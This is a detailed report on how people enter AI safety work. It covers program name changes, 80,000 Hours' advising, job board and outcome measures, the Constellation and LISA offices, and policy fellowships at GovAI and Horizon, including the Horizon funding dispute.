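| AGI Safety Fundamentals | AI Safety Fundamentals | Between late 2022 and August 2023 | A wider audience | Inferred |
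| AI Safety Fundamentals | BlueDot Impact, with a title for each course | By 2026 | One public name instead of several | Inferred |
| SERI MATS | MATS | 2023 | A separate charity | Charity stated, link to the name inferred |
| ML Alignment Theory Scholars | Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security | By May 2026 | Less theory and a wider range of subjects | Inferred |
| CERI Fellowship | ERA Cambridge Fellowship | December 2022 | Confusion with similar names, new applicants, freedom to move | Stated |
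| ERA Cambridge Fellowship | ERA:AI Fellowship | After 2023 | AI became the only subject | Change of subject stated, link to the name inferred |
| CHERI | Pivotal Research | 2024 | Work outside Switzerland | Stated |
| OxAI safety and governance team | OAISI | Summer 2024 | An independent body for AI safety at Oxford | Stated |
| Harvard AI Safety Team | AI Safety Student Team | Between 2023 and October 2024 | Unknown | None given |
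| CEA's Organizer Support Program, for AI safety groups | Fieldbuilder Support Program | 2024 | Independence from CEA and reach beyond EA | Stated |
| Fieldbuilder Support Program | Pathfinder Fellowship | July 2025 | Merger with Open Philanthropy's funding for organisers | Stated |

The dates give limited support to the theory that the programs changed their names to distance themselves from effective altruism after FTX collapsed. None of the programs mentioned FTX in their stated reasons, though an organisation with that motive might well not disclose it. BlueDot's founders chose their name before the collapse, and BlueDot Impact told a reader that the search for one had begun in summer 2021. Shiralkar announced ERA 32 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, which is suspiciously close, but a new nonprofit with its own recruitment plans had probably taken longer than that to prepare.

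The old names also fit the theory badly. Apart from EA Cambridge, none of the organisations that changed their names had "effective altruism" in them. CHERI dropped "Swiss" and "existential risk", and MATS dropped the initials of an existential risk initiative. CERI's organisers kept "existential risk" in December 2022, when they named their new nonprofit the Existential Risk Alliance, an unlikely choice for anyone trying to hide a connection with EA. They stopped emphasising the term only after they had narrowed the fellowship to AI.

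A new name did not necessarily change how people in the movement saw a program. One reader of Pivotal's announcement joked that EA now had two "Blue Dots" and two "Pivotals", none with "effective", "institute" or "initiative" in its name. The other BlueDot works in biosecurity, and some people in that field were annoyed that the two shared a name.

There is better evidence that organizers wanted to reach new people. Covarrubias wanted a separate identity partly to reach people outside EA, and the founders of the Harvard group had made a similar argument when they started it. Shiralkar said only that a new name might reach a different part of the fellowship's target audience. This motive can be hard to distinguish from distancing, since a name that appeals to outsiders will usually refer less to EA. Jeyapragasan came closest to giving both reasons openly. The 2023 comparison listed EA's damaged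 reputation among the arguments for AI safety groups, and added that salaries and office rent would look less odd if a group did not present itself as altruistic. But Jeyapragasan was discussing which groups to build, and did not say that any existing program had changed its name for these reasons.

The funder's descriptions changed too. Good Ventures lists the grants to CHERI under "growing and empowering the EA community", while Open Philanthropy lists them under growing the community focused on "global catastrophic risk reduction". The two websites differ in the same way on a £661,720 grant to ERA. The EA wording is probably older, because the 2024 grant for Harvard and MIT is listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The recipients and amounts are identical on both websites, so the label alone is not enough to judge how closely a program is tied to EA.

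Changes in legal status and subject better explain why MATS changed its name. It dropped the Stanford initiative's name around the time it became a separate charity. SERI had started the program for theorists, but by summer 2026 theory was only one of five tracks at MATS, alongside experimental work, policy, technical governance and computing infrastructure, so the old name no longer described most of what fellows did.

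The hardest change to explain is the Cambridge course's, which dropped "AGI" from its title. BlueDot has given no public reason. The term might have put off newcomers, or "AI safety" might have suited a course with a growing governance track. But the change came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when AGI was becoming a common subject in the news, and BlueDot has since brought the term back in AGI Strategy, the introductory course it now recommends to everyone.

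## 80,000 Hours as a route into fellowships

A student whose university has no AI safety group can still find most of the same fellowships through 80,000 Hours, a free career advice service. It is named after the rough number of hours in a career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

For most of the time since it began in 2011, 80,000 Hours was a project of a larger effective altruist charity. OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a copy of the charity's public record, still lists 80,000 Hours as one of its projects and gives the charity's former name as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

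80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025 and now consists of two British organisations. A registered charity receives donations and owns the intellectual property, while a nonprofit company runs the services. 80,000 Hours explained on the EA Forum that the company is not a charity because the British regulator may not consider advice about jobs at for-profit businesses clearly charitable. This matters for AI safety because many of the jobs are at AI companies.

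The split made 80,000 Hours legally independent, but its board members still have close ties to the movement. Of the seven board members that 80,000 Hours (2025) announced, two worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism or were about to, and a third worked for Open Philanthropy. The others included a former chief executive of METR and a deputy director at the UK AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024, up from $3.2 million in 2020, and had 50 staff by early 2026. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of 80,000 Hours, MATS and BlueDot.

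### The decision to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours had long put existential risks first, but it also advised people on global health, animal welfare and climate change. In early 2025 it decided to focus its new work on AGI while keeping its older articles online. It explained in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it made this change because it thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI within the next decade. On the EA Forum, it gave an earlier date, 2030.

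In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) names three main concerns: AI systems that seek power, people who use AI to concentrate power, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It says it would change its focus if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. Its reasoning is still recognisably effective altruist, since the organisation counts everyone's welfare equally, gives great weight to future generations, and compares problems by the movement's usual criteria.

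### Articles, podcasts and videos

All the main services grew between 2020 and 2024, according to the figures that 80,000 Hours published in its review of 2023 to mid-2025.

| Service | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3,451,562 | 4,585,338 | 6,610,707 |
| Podcast listening and viewing hours | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Clicks on job board vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
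| Applications for advising | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

Much of the growth in website visits came from advertising. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back in 2025 after finding that attracting promising users this way cost more than it wanted. Website visits fell that year.

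The 80,000 Hours career guide teaches readers how to choose a problem and plan a career. Its career reviews describe specific kinds of work, and other articles explain why certain problems matter. In July 2025, the organization also published a list of resources for learning technical AI safety, according to *EA organization updates July 2025* (2025). A programmer could read about the risks, use the list to decide what to study, and later apply to a bootcamp or fellowship.

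In a discussion of an earlier review, the head of marketing at 80,000 Hours said that people took about two years, on average, to make an important career change after first hearing of the organisation. By that estimate, someone who entered a fellowship in 2025 might have found the website in 2023 and seen many other sources of advice in between.

The podcast has long interviews with researchers and policy specialists, and most of its audience time now comes from YouTube. 80,000 Hours reaches many more people with short documentaries. Its first documentary for a new channel, AI in Context, was a 34-minute video about *AI 2027* that had 5.1 million views by the time of the review.

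In a comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one viewer described how a prominent link led from the YouTube video to a careers page and then to the job board, where three of the top five vacancies were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The viewer objected that safety work at these companies often helps them release more capable products. Assuming that 1% of viewers considered changing careers, the viewer estimated that tens of thousands of people would follow this path.

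### The job board

The job board is the most direct route to a fellowship because it links to application forms. 80,000 Hours published 5,498 vacancies there in 2024. The board includes positions that build "career capital", the skills, contacts and credentials that might help someone do important work later. It has a separate collection of courses, fellowships and internships.

Staff choose which vacancies to include on the job board, but usually spend less than a minute on one if they already know the organisation and the type of role. 80,000 Hours lists roles that it thinks could be among the best options for some of its readers, and does not necessarily endorse everything the organisations do. Since the change of strategy, staff have given work on AI more prominence on the board and spent less time looking for vacancies in global health, climate change and animal welfare.

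ARENA names the job board as one of its few recruitment channels, so the board is useful to people already looking for AI safety training and to people who have never heard of it. Someone who has finished a BlueDot course might search the board for a bootcamp and then tell ARENA that they came through 80,000 Hours.

### Getting an advising call

Advisers at 80,000 Hours help people compare careers, suggest next steps and introduce them to specialists or employers. Zac Kenton, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, says such introductions played a big part in getting an internship at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Kenton also says 80,000 Hours helped with an application for an effective altruist grant to research AI safety. The grant and internship served much the same purpose as a fellowship does now.

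Calls are much harder to get than they used to be. In 2020 there was about one call for every three applications, and in 2024 about one for every seven. 80,000 Hours has since raised its standards further. It also offers calls to some people who have not applied but could contribute to AI safety soon.

80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* lists the criteria for applicants. They should make social impact one of their main career goals and approach it analytically. They should also be able to do well in a demanding career and want to work on one of the organisation's priority problems, especially AI risk. 80,000 Hours looks for some knowledge of the ideas in its career guide too. It says it is most helpful to people who are serious about promoting welfare over the long term and are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress.

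80,000 Hours now uses software to do the first review of applications. It developed the software's criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had read and more than 6,000 calls. When it is highly confident that staff would agree with the software's decision, it may accept that decision without a human review.

People who don't get a call can use an AI adviser instead. *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) introduced a chatbot that can search the job board and send emails about deadlines. Addison found that it would help users look for animal welfare work if asked, but would raise AI safety if they asked which cause to choose. Users gave it an average of 6 out of 7 in 911 ratings. The chatbot asks for the rating after its fourth message, so the average leaves out people who gave up earlier and doesn't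 measure whether the advice led to a job.

### What 80,000 Hours has measured

80,000 Hours has not published how many people it has helped into fellowships. The nearest figures are for its job board. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity there in 2024, including jobs, volunteer projects and grants. It thought the true number could be up to three times as high, because people often report placements late or not at all. Even at that number, there would be about one placement for every 2,300 clicks.

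80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, covering the second half of 2025, reports a survey of 91 organisations about its job board. 80,000 Hours learned of about 181 new placements. It grouped fellowships under "other placements", with contract work, volunteering and scholarships, and named MATS and the Horizon Fellowship, an American policy program, as examples it was particularly excited about. Some people therefore reached MATS through the board, but the category is too broad to show how many.

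Only 45 organisations gave usable answers about the quality of candidates, and about 21% of their top candidates had come from the board. The update doesn't make clear whether 91 organisations replied or 80,000 Hours contacted 91, so the response rate is unknown. The figures also include people who might have found the same vacancy elsewhere. This is quite likely for MATS, which also advertises on other sites that people in AI safety read.

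80,000 Hours uses a stricter test for its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates. In the first part of 2025, it counted 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone who had not applied some other way and whom it had not already been considering. This count is a much better measure of the difference 80,000 Hours made, but it covers jobs rather than fellowships.

80,000 Hours asked users in its 2022 survey whether it had changed their careers, and 1,021 said it had increased their impact. Staff classified 266 of these respondents as having made a significant change, meaning they took a different job or graduate course that they would have had at least a 30% chance of not taking without 80,000 Hours. If the chance were 30% in every case, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the 266 changes, but the true number could be much higher because 30% was the minimum.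 A short fellowship might not count under this definition, because it is not clearly a job or a graduate course.

80,000 Hours advertised the survey in its newsletter and podcast, on the EA Forum and on social media, and emailed people it had advised or turned down. Anyone who had used its services could answer, so there is no meaningful response rate. The team also sent personal requests to people it believed it had helped, who were probably more likely than other users to report a change.

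80,000 Hours says 76% of the people it advised changed their plans to something with higher impact, but this figure is hard to interpret because it relies on those people's own judgement and the advising page gives no sample size or date. The automated review could allow a better test, in which 80,000 Hours would follow up applicants who narrowly qualified for a call and similar applicants who narrowly missed one. The difference in how many entered AI safety fellowships would give a reasonable estimate of the effect of advising.

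### Programs that send people to 80,000 Hours

Fellowships also direct applicants to 80,000 Hours. MATS recommends the 80,000 Hours career guide, podcast and job board in its guidance on how to get in, and lists 80,000 Hours first among organisations that offer free advising calls. *Advisors*, a list for people who want to contribute to AI safety, also puts 80,000 Hours first, with a warning that the organisation does not accept everyone.

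80,000 Hours now also receives information about people from other parts of the field. *Fill out this census*, a survey of people interested in reducing AI risk, has begun collecting answers through the 80,000 Hours website. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised for someone to expand its database of candidates, partly through partnerships with fellowships. About half of the people employers hired in its searches had never been in the database, and fellowships are an obvious place to find such candidates. A person may therefore use 80,000 Hours before, during and after a fellowship.

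### Does coming through 80,000 Hours mean coming through effective altruism?

80,000 Hours describes itself as part of the effective altruism "ecosystem", but says its audience is much wider than the movement. Its reviews report that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism. The survey was of effective altruists, so this figure doesn't show how many 80,000 Hours users were part of the movement.

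The two shares can be very different. In 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members, and 59% of that is about 4,400 people. The 80,000 Hours newsletter had 562,535 subscribers at the end of 2024, so even if all 4,400 subscribed, they would make up less than 1% of subscribers. Fellowship applicants are probably much more involved than the average subscriber, so the share among them should be higher, but there is no good estimate of how much.

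The 2022 user survey gives higher but less reliable figures. When they encountered 80,000 Hours, 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism. Only 4% said they did not engage with effective altruism at all, and 38% reported considerable or high engagement. These results overstate the connection because 80,000 Hours recruited respondents through the EA Forum and other effective altruist channels.

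The survey's categories further overstated involvement in effective altruism. A person could appear quite involved simply by using 80,000 Hours. Spending about five hours on its website was an example of "mild" engagement, subscribing to its podcast was "moderate", and applying for its career coaching was "considerable". The lowest category was for people who had heard of effective altruism but had not engaged with it, so people who had never heard of it had no suitable answer.

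How much effective altruism users now see depends on which service they use. Before applying for advising, newcomers can prepare by reading the career guide or *The Precipice*, listening to the podcast series *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*, or joining an introductory EA program. Most people who get a call have probably encountered the movement's ideas, whether or not they know where the ideas came from. Job board users need no such preparation. The board's description of how staff choose vacancies explains why future generations matter, but mentions effective altruism only in links to other boards.

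80,000 Hours has not committed to presenting itself purely as an AI organisation. Its marketing team has been trying to reach "AI-first" audiences, whose interest starts with AI rather than with doing good in general. But in September 2025 its web director argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that the website should keep teaching effective altruist ideas and explicitly encourage people to join the movement. The director was not speaking for the whole organisation, but said this view was shaping the web team's strategy.

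"80,000 Hours" is too broad an answer for a fellowship that wants to learn how applicants found it. Someone who had an advising call has probably spent time with effective altruist ideas, while someone who clicked on a vacancy on the job board may not know about them. Asking which service applicants used, and whether they had heard of effective altruism before using it, would distinguish the two groups.

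## Constellation and LISA, the offices that host fellows

Many fellows spend their program in one of two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley or the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) near Old Street in London. Someone who came from a machine learning job may first meet effective altruists there, after a program has accepted them.

### How Constellation grew out of Redwood

Redwood Research, the lab that ran the MLAB bootcamp, created Constellation. Redwood described it in an early job advertisement on the EA Forum as a place for "longtermist organizations" to share knowledge and work together. Staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, often worked there. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy sat on Redwood's board.

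People from about 20 organisations used the office by June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Constellation was still a Redwood project then, but it is now a separate nonprofit. Its first chief executive, Nate Thomas, had co-founded Redwood and is now an adviser. The interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving.

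Constellation once called itself a home for longtermists. It now says it wants people to develop and govern transformative AI safely, and it lists three dangers: permanent loss of control to AI systems, mass deaths or human extinction, and entrenched authoritarian rule. Both longtermists and people with no interest in the far future could worry about all three.

More than 300 people visit Constellation in a typical week. It selects its members from applicants and gives some individuals and teams continuing access. Researchers can also apply for a temporary place. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* lasts three to six months and is for people who already work on AI safety full time. It covers housing, travel and meals but normally pays no stipend, so it suits researchers whose employers keep paying them. Constellation expects fellows to come in about three days a week, and nobody can stay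 more than six months in any two years.

### The Astra Fellowship

People still trying to enter the field can apply for the Astra Fellowship. Constellation announced Astra and the visiting program together on the EA Forum in late 2023, with about 20 places in each. Both began on 8 January 2024. The visiting researchers stayed until 1 March and the Astra fellows until 1 April.

Four of the first Astra mentors, including Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, also mentored at MATS that winter, and a reader asked how applicants should choose between the programs. One reply recommended Astra to anyone interested mainly in governance, for which MATS then had no mentors. Astra also had mentors from Open Philanthropy who worked on "worldview investigations", attempts to answer big questions such as when transformative AI might arrive.

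Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* now lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month. Fellows who run experiments also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants should be motivated to reduce catastrophic risk but do not need previous work in AI safety. The strategy and governance stream is harder for newcomers to enter because its applicants need to know the arguments about catastrophic risk well.

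Of that stream's 34 mentors, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, including Claire Zabel and a former grantee, Catherine Brewer. The others mostly work at think tanks and nonprofits, including two at RAND. None is listed under a government body or a large AI developer. Five of the experimental stream's 11 mentors work at Redwood. Three work at OpenAI or Anthropic and take part through their companies' own fellowships, which Constellation helps to run.

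Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety, which would be at least 16 people if all 20 places were filled. As at MATS, some of them would probably have entered the field anyway. During Astra, two fellows, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, started working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on the scenario that became *AI 2027*. The scenario and the 80,000 Hours video about it have reached people who may never have heard of Constellation.

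Constellation and Kairos, the nonprofit that supports student groups, also started a three-month residency for "generalists", who mostly organise and support other people's work. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first residents' projects. Two residents run a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety, and others help university groups.

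Berkeley has two other well-known sites. The research nonprofit FAR.AI runs FAR Labs, a shared office. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, runs Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and longer events.

### LISA

LISA opened in September 2023, and its team announced it in early 2024. The six team members included Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who run MATS, and James Fox, who directed ARENA's fourth round later that year. The advisory board included Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot, Callum McDougall of ARENA and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. All three organisations used the office, so the people behind LISA came largely from its tenants.

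In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues gave practical reasons for opening the office. London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and many good engineers could not or would not move to California because of visas or family. The founders also wanted to help people who had finished a fellowship but had no job yet. Even strong MATS alumni were struggling to find jobs, and they tended to be less productive when they worked alone.

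LISA's first resident organisations were Apollo, BlueDot and the start-up Leap Labs. Individual researchers with ties to several British universities, Anthropic and the security company Lakera also worked there. LISA hosted ARENA and MATS's London extension, as well as the research programs PIBBSS and LASR Labs. It later hosted Pivotal's fellowship.

LASR participants work full time with a supervisor on research they aim to publish. LASR Labs reports that half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort were accepted to the NeurIPS conference, and that 90% of alumni from earlier cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It names the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving among their employers.

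LISA's founders planned to judge applicants on research ability, "cultural fit" and agreement with LISA's mission. Long-term residents would usually need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, perhaps from a MATS mentor, a doctoral supervisor or an employer. The advisory board would help decide, which gave existing tenants a say over new ones. At that point people heard about LISA only by word of mouth, so a capable researcher with no friends in the field could easily have missed it. Fellows at ARENA or LASR skip this admissions process because their places include a desk at LISA.

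LISA became a registered charity in January 2025. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, a senior barrister chairs its board, which includes Kidd and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

### What a newcomer gets from an office

Some of the benefits are small and practical. Fox and colleagues pointed out that in an ordinary office nobody can help set up a machine learning library or spend ten minutes looking for flaws in an idea about interpretability. For visiting programs, LISA also offers lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast and groups that discuss new papers.

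Participants in ARENA's eighth round, in 2026, repeatedly said they had learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. LISA arranges some of these meetings. For one dinner, it invited 30 fellows from ERA and a biosecurity program in Cambridge to meet people from the London office.

These conversations can lead to work. Two participants in that round were in hiring processes that began because they were at ARENA or LISA, and ARENA reported one such case in the previous round. ARENA alumni also move on to MATS, LASR and Pivotal, all of which have used the same office. At Constellation, a fellowship can serve as a long trial for a job. Michael Chen worked with the evaluator METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Shlegeris mentored Aryan Bhatt, who then joined Redwood. Bhatt now leads a team there and mentors Astra fellows.

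Newcomers also pick up the views of the people around them. Anthropic researcher Sam Marks says in a testimonial on Constellation's *Network & Research* that conversations there were essential in forming his views on the dangers of AI and on which research to prioritise. An ARENA participant said their most valuable gain included "generally orienting myself to what people seem to think is important". Such guidance can save a beginner months on a dead end, but it can also teach them to defer to the people they happen to work near. LISA's founders recognised the danger of groupthink and planned to admit people with a wide range of research agendas.

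At the end of ARENA's eighth round, 18 of the 26 participants said their career goals had changed at least partly during the program. They had spent those weeks doing ARENA's exercises in LISA's office, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to the office.

### How ARENA participants rate LISA

ARENA asks participants about LISA when the program ends. The table compares their average rating of the office with how much they enjoyed ARENA overall, both out of 10.

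| Round | Participants | Being at LISA | Enjoyment of ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (2024) | 33 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| 5.0 (2025) | 28 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 (2025) | 27 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| 7.0 (2026) | 29 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| 8.0 (2026) | 26 | 9.4 | 8.8 |

Participants clearly like working at LISA, but their ratings may have risen between the fourth and fifth rounds partly because ARENA changed the question. In the fourth round, ARENA asked how valuable it was to be in the LISA environment. In the fifth, it asked to what extent being there had "contributed positively" to the experience, which is easier to agree with. A pleasant office with good food could score highly on the second question even if nobody made a useful contact.

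Individual ratings also varied, which the averages don't show. In the eighth round, 21 of the 26 participants gave LISA a perfect 10. The overall average was 9.4, so the other five gave it about 7 on average. Four participants complained that crowding made it hard to concentrate. LISA already held 80 to 100 people during the fourth round, in 2024, and has become busier since.

Both ratings were highest in the seventh round and fell in the eighth, so people who enjoyed ARENA more may have been more generous about the building. They also answered at the end of several intense weeks with new friends, before they could know whether those friendships would help them find work. None had taken ARENA anywhere else. Other organisers teach ARENA's exercises in Oxford and part-time. Surveying their alumni and ARENA's a year later about who had introduced them to their employers would give a better idea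 of what the office adds, though it still would not show how many of the introductions were to effective altruists.

### Whose network fellows join

The offices can be seen as a second way into effective altruism for people who got into a program without ties to the movement. A strategy fellow at Constellation has a good chance of working under a grantmaker from Coefficient Giving, which also funds both offices. If the fellow later wants to start an organisation, they will already know people at the most likely funder and may have learned to see the field's problems as that funder does. The movement's opportunities board tags the *Astra Fellowship* as a way to increase "engagement with EA".

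Fellows in London can also encounter effective altruism through LISA's events. More than 120 people signed up for a conversation with Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, and another session was for people who had just been to EA Global, the movement's conference. LISA's calendar also includes technical talks, such as one on automating research into AI control, and fellows can choose which events to attend.

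The offices can also be seen as ordinary professional hubs for a field that has grown beyond effective altruism. Constellation says its visiting fellows come from universities, AI companies, think tanks, governments and nonprofits. In November 2025 it held a day of talks for people in industry, and it arranges visits for senior decision-makers who want to learn about AI risk. Its staff include a former Tesla chief of staff and a civil rights lawyer, though one of its research managers has worked at Pivotal and ERA and was a summer fellow at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

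ARENA's cohorts are based at LISA. The sixth round included people from cybersecurity, medical technology and management consulting, and participants ranged in age from 18 to 53. Only one participant in the seventh round was working as an effective altruist organiser. Guest speakers in 2026 came from organisations including Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo.

The organisations based in the offices have changed less than the people who pass through. LASR Labs' call for its summer 2026 round names Apollo, BlueDot, ARENA and Pivotal as groups whose researchers use LISA. The first three were there when LISA was announced. All four specialise in AI safety, and none is a university department, a government body or a company that builds frontier models. People from such places mostly come to LISA as individuals. Constellation started with a few longtermist organisations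 and has broadened more than LISA. Its mentors now include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and RAND, but more of its strategy mentors still come from Coefficient Giving than from anywhere else.

The first view therefore fits Astra's strategy fellows better, and the second fits the engineers and doctoral students who take ARENA at LISA. Most fellows in either office join a network of AI safety specialists in which effective altruists are common and control much of the money. Fellows can become part of this network without ever considering themselves effective altruists. The programs could find out how often this happens by asking fellows, on arrival and again a year later, whether they go to the movement's events and have applied to its funders.

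## Policy fellowships at GovAI, Horizon and Talos

Astra's strategy stream is a fairly new route into AI policy, and three other nonprofits have run policy fellowships for longer. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trains researchers in London and Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in the American government and in think tanks, and the Talos Network places people in European policy organisations, mostly in Brussels. Each started with effective altruist money or inside an institution close to the movement. Their fellows work with politicians and officials who may distrust ties to effective altruism, and Horizon's ties drew news coverage in 2023.

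### GovAI

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI, it succeeded two earlier research groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford did not allow a dual appointment, so GovAI left the university and became an independent nonprofit. GovAI explained the change in a post addressed to "the EA community".

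GovAI already had a fellowship at Oxford. The current version, the Seasonal Fellowship, lasts three months. Each fellow has a supervisor and researches a question of their choice, which may lead to a report, journal article or op-ed. In Washington, fellows spend the first two weeks exploring AI policy before settling on a proposal. They also attend seminars and question experts.

In 2025 GovAI ran two cohorts in London and its first in Washington. Its annual report, GovAI (2026), lists 81 fellows in one place and 74 in another. The higher figure was a 125% increase, which implies 36 fellows in 2024, so the program at least doubled by either count. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000. If all of them were for the fellowship, GovAI accepted about one applicant in 220, compared with about one in 18 at MATS in summer 2026.

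According to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, applicants to the Washington round answered written questions and took an abstract reasoning test, and GovAI then held interviews and checked references. It looked for clear and even-handed writing, relevant expertise, good judgement about which research to prioritise, and "a serious interest" in a career helping society manage the arrival of advanced AI. MATS asked for a ranking of risks that summer, but GovAI's criteria included nothing similar, so an applicant concerned mainly with competition with China or AI's effect on jobs could meet them as easily as one who feared extinction.

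The round paid $21,000 and was open only to people with the right to work in the United States. GovAI calls the program bipartisan and wants fellows from different political backgrounds.

GovAI moved from Oxford to central London in April 2025 and planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026. Its next rounds run from 7 June to 27 August 2027 in both cities. London now has an "applied" track for people who work in areas such as communications, fundraising and operations. GovAI says outside organisations suggest some of the projects, and that these organisations have included the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, one of GovAI's funders.

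About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are studying, in temporary roles, or working in other fields, including other parts of AI safety. Some alumni now work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the program provides staff to AI companies as well as to the bodies that might regulate them.

### How Horizon places people in government

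Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, earned a doctorate in political science, worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI, and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While recruiting for CSET in 2019, Zwetsloot met many people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and few programs could train them first.

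Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Zwetsloot, reports that the foundation incubated the program and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon became a separate nonprofit after that first round. Zwetsloot now runs it with Joan Gass, according to fundsforNGOs, a grants website.

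Applicants need expertise in a technology, which can be self-taught, but they don't need policy experience. They answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort, which had three levels.

| Level | Typical experience | Length | Base salary |
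|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no doctorate | 6 months, think tanks only | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a doctorate | 12 months, renewable | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months, renewable | $190,000 or more |

Fellows first train part-time from January to March, mostly online, while keeping their jobs or studies. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then meet policy specialists during a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach the organisations they want to work for. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but each organisation decides whether to host a fellow. Nearly all fellows find a place, and most get several offers. Horizon pays them once they start, and the host directs their work.

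In 2023, when the usual salary was $105,000, Zwetsloot said that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Horizon has since added a program for which this concern matters less. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a fellowship for experienced people who can start work on AI security in executive offices as soon as possible. Most fellows would earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows would earn at least $250,000.

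Horizon reported more than 100 fellows and alumni in its 2026 call, up from more than 85 in the previous year's. It also reported that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The fellowship is therefore a way into permanent government work, which is why its critics think it matters.

### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, summarised the allegations. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the Senate majority leader develop AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.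 Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees involved in writing AI rules.

Politico described the fellows as tied to a network that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared this would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a partisan retelling of the story, quotes the AI researcher Deborah Raji objecting to proposals to license AI developers. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the dominant firms because only some companies could cope with it. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to one of those firms, OpenAI, in 2017.

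Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. He said Horizon's staff had initially worked as consultants to the foundation, but only until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows directly. He also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. He said Horizon took no policy positions and would refuse money from a donor who wanted to influence particular policies. By then its supporters also included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

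Both sides accept that Open Philanthropy helped to launch Horizon and paid for the fellowship's first class, and that Horizon's fellows worked in offices dealing with AI policy. Lazzaro reports that the arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government. The two sides disagree about who controls the fellows and whether the fellows have changed policy.

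Horizon and its funder answered the charge that Open Philanthropy gave fellows instructions, although their evidence is mostly their own word. They did less to address the subtler concern that a foundation can influence an office's agenda by paying for some kinds of expertise and not others, even if it never speaks to a fellow. Horizon also chooses whom to train, so hosts pick from a group it has already selected.

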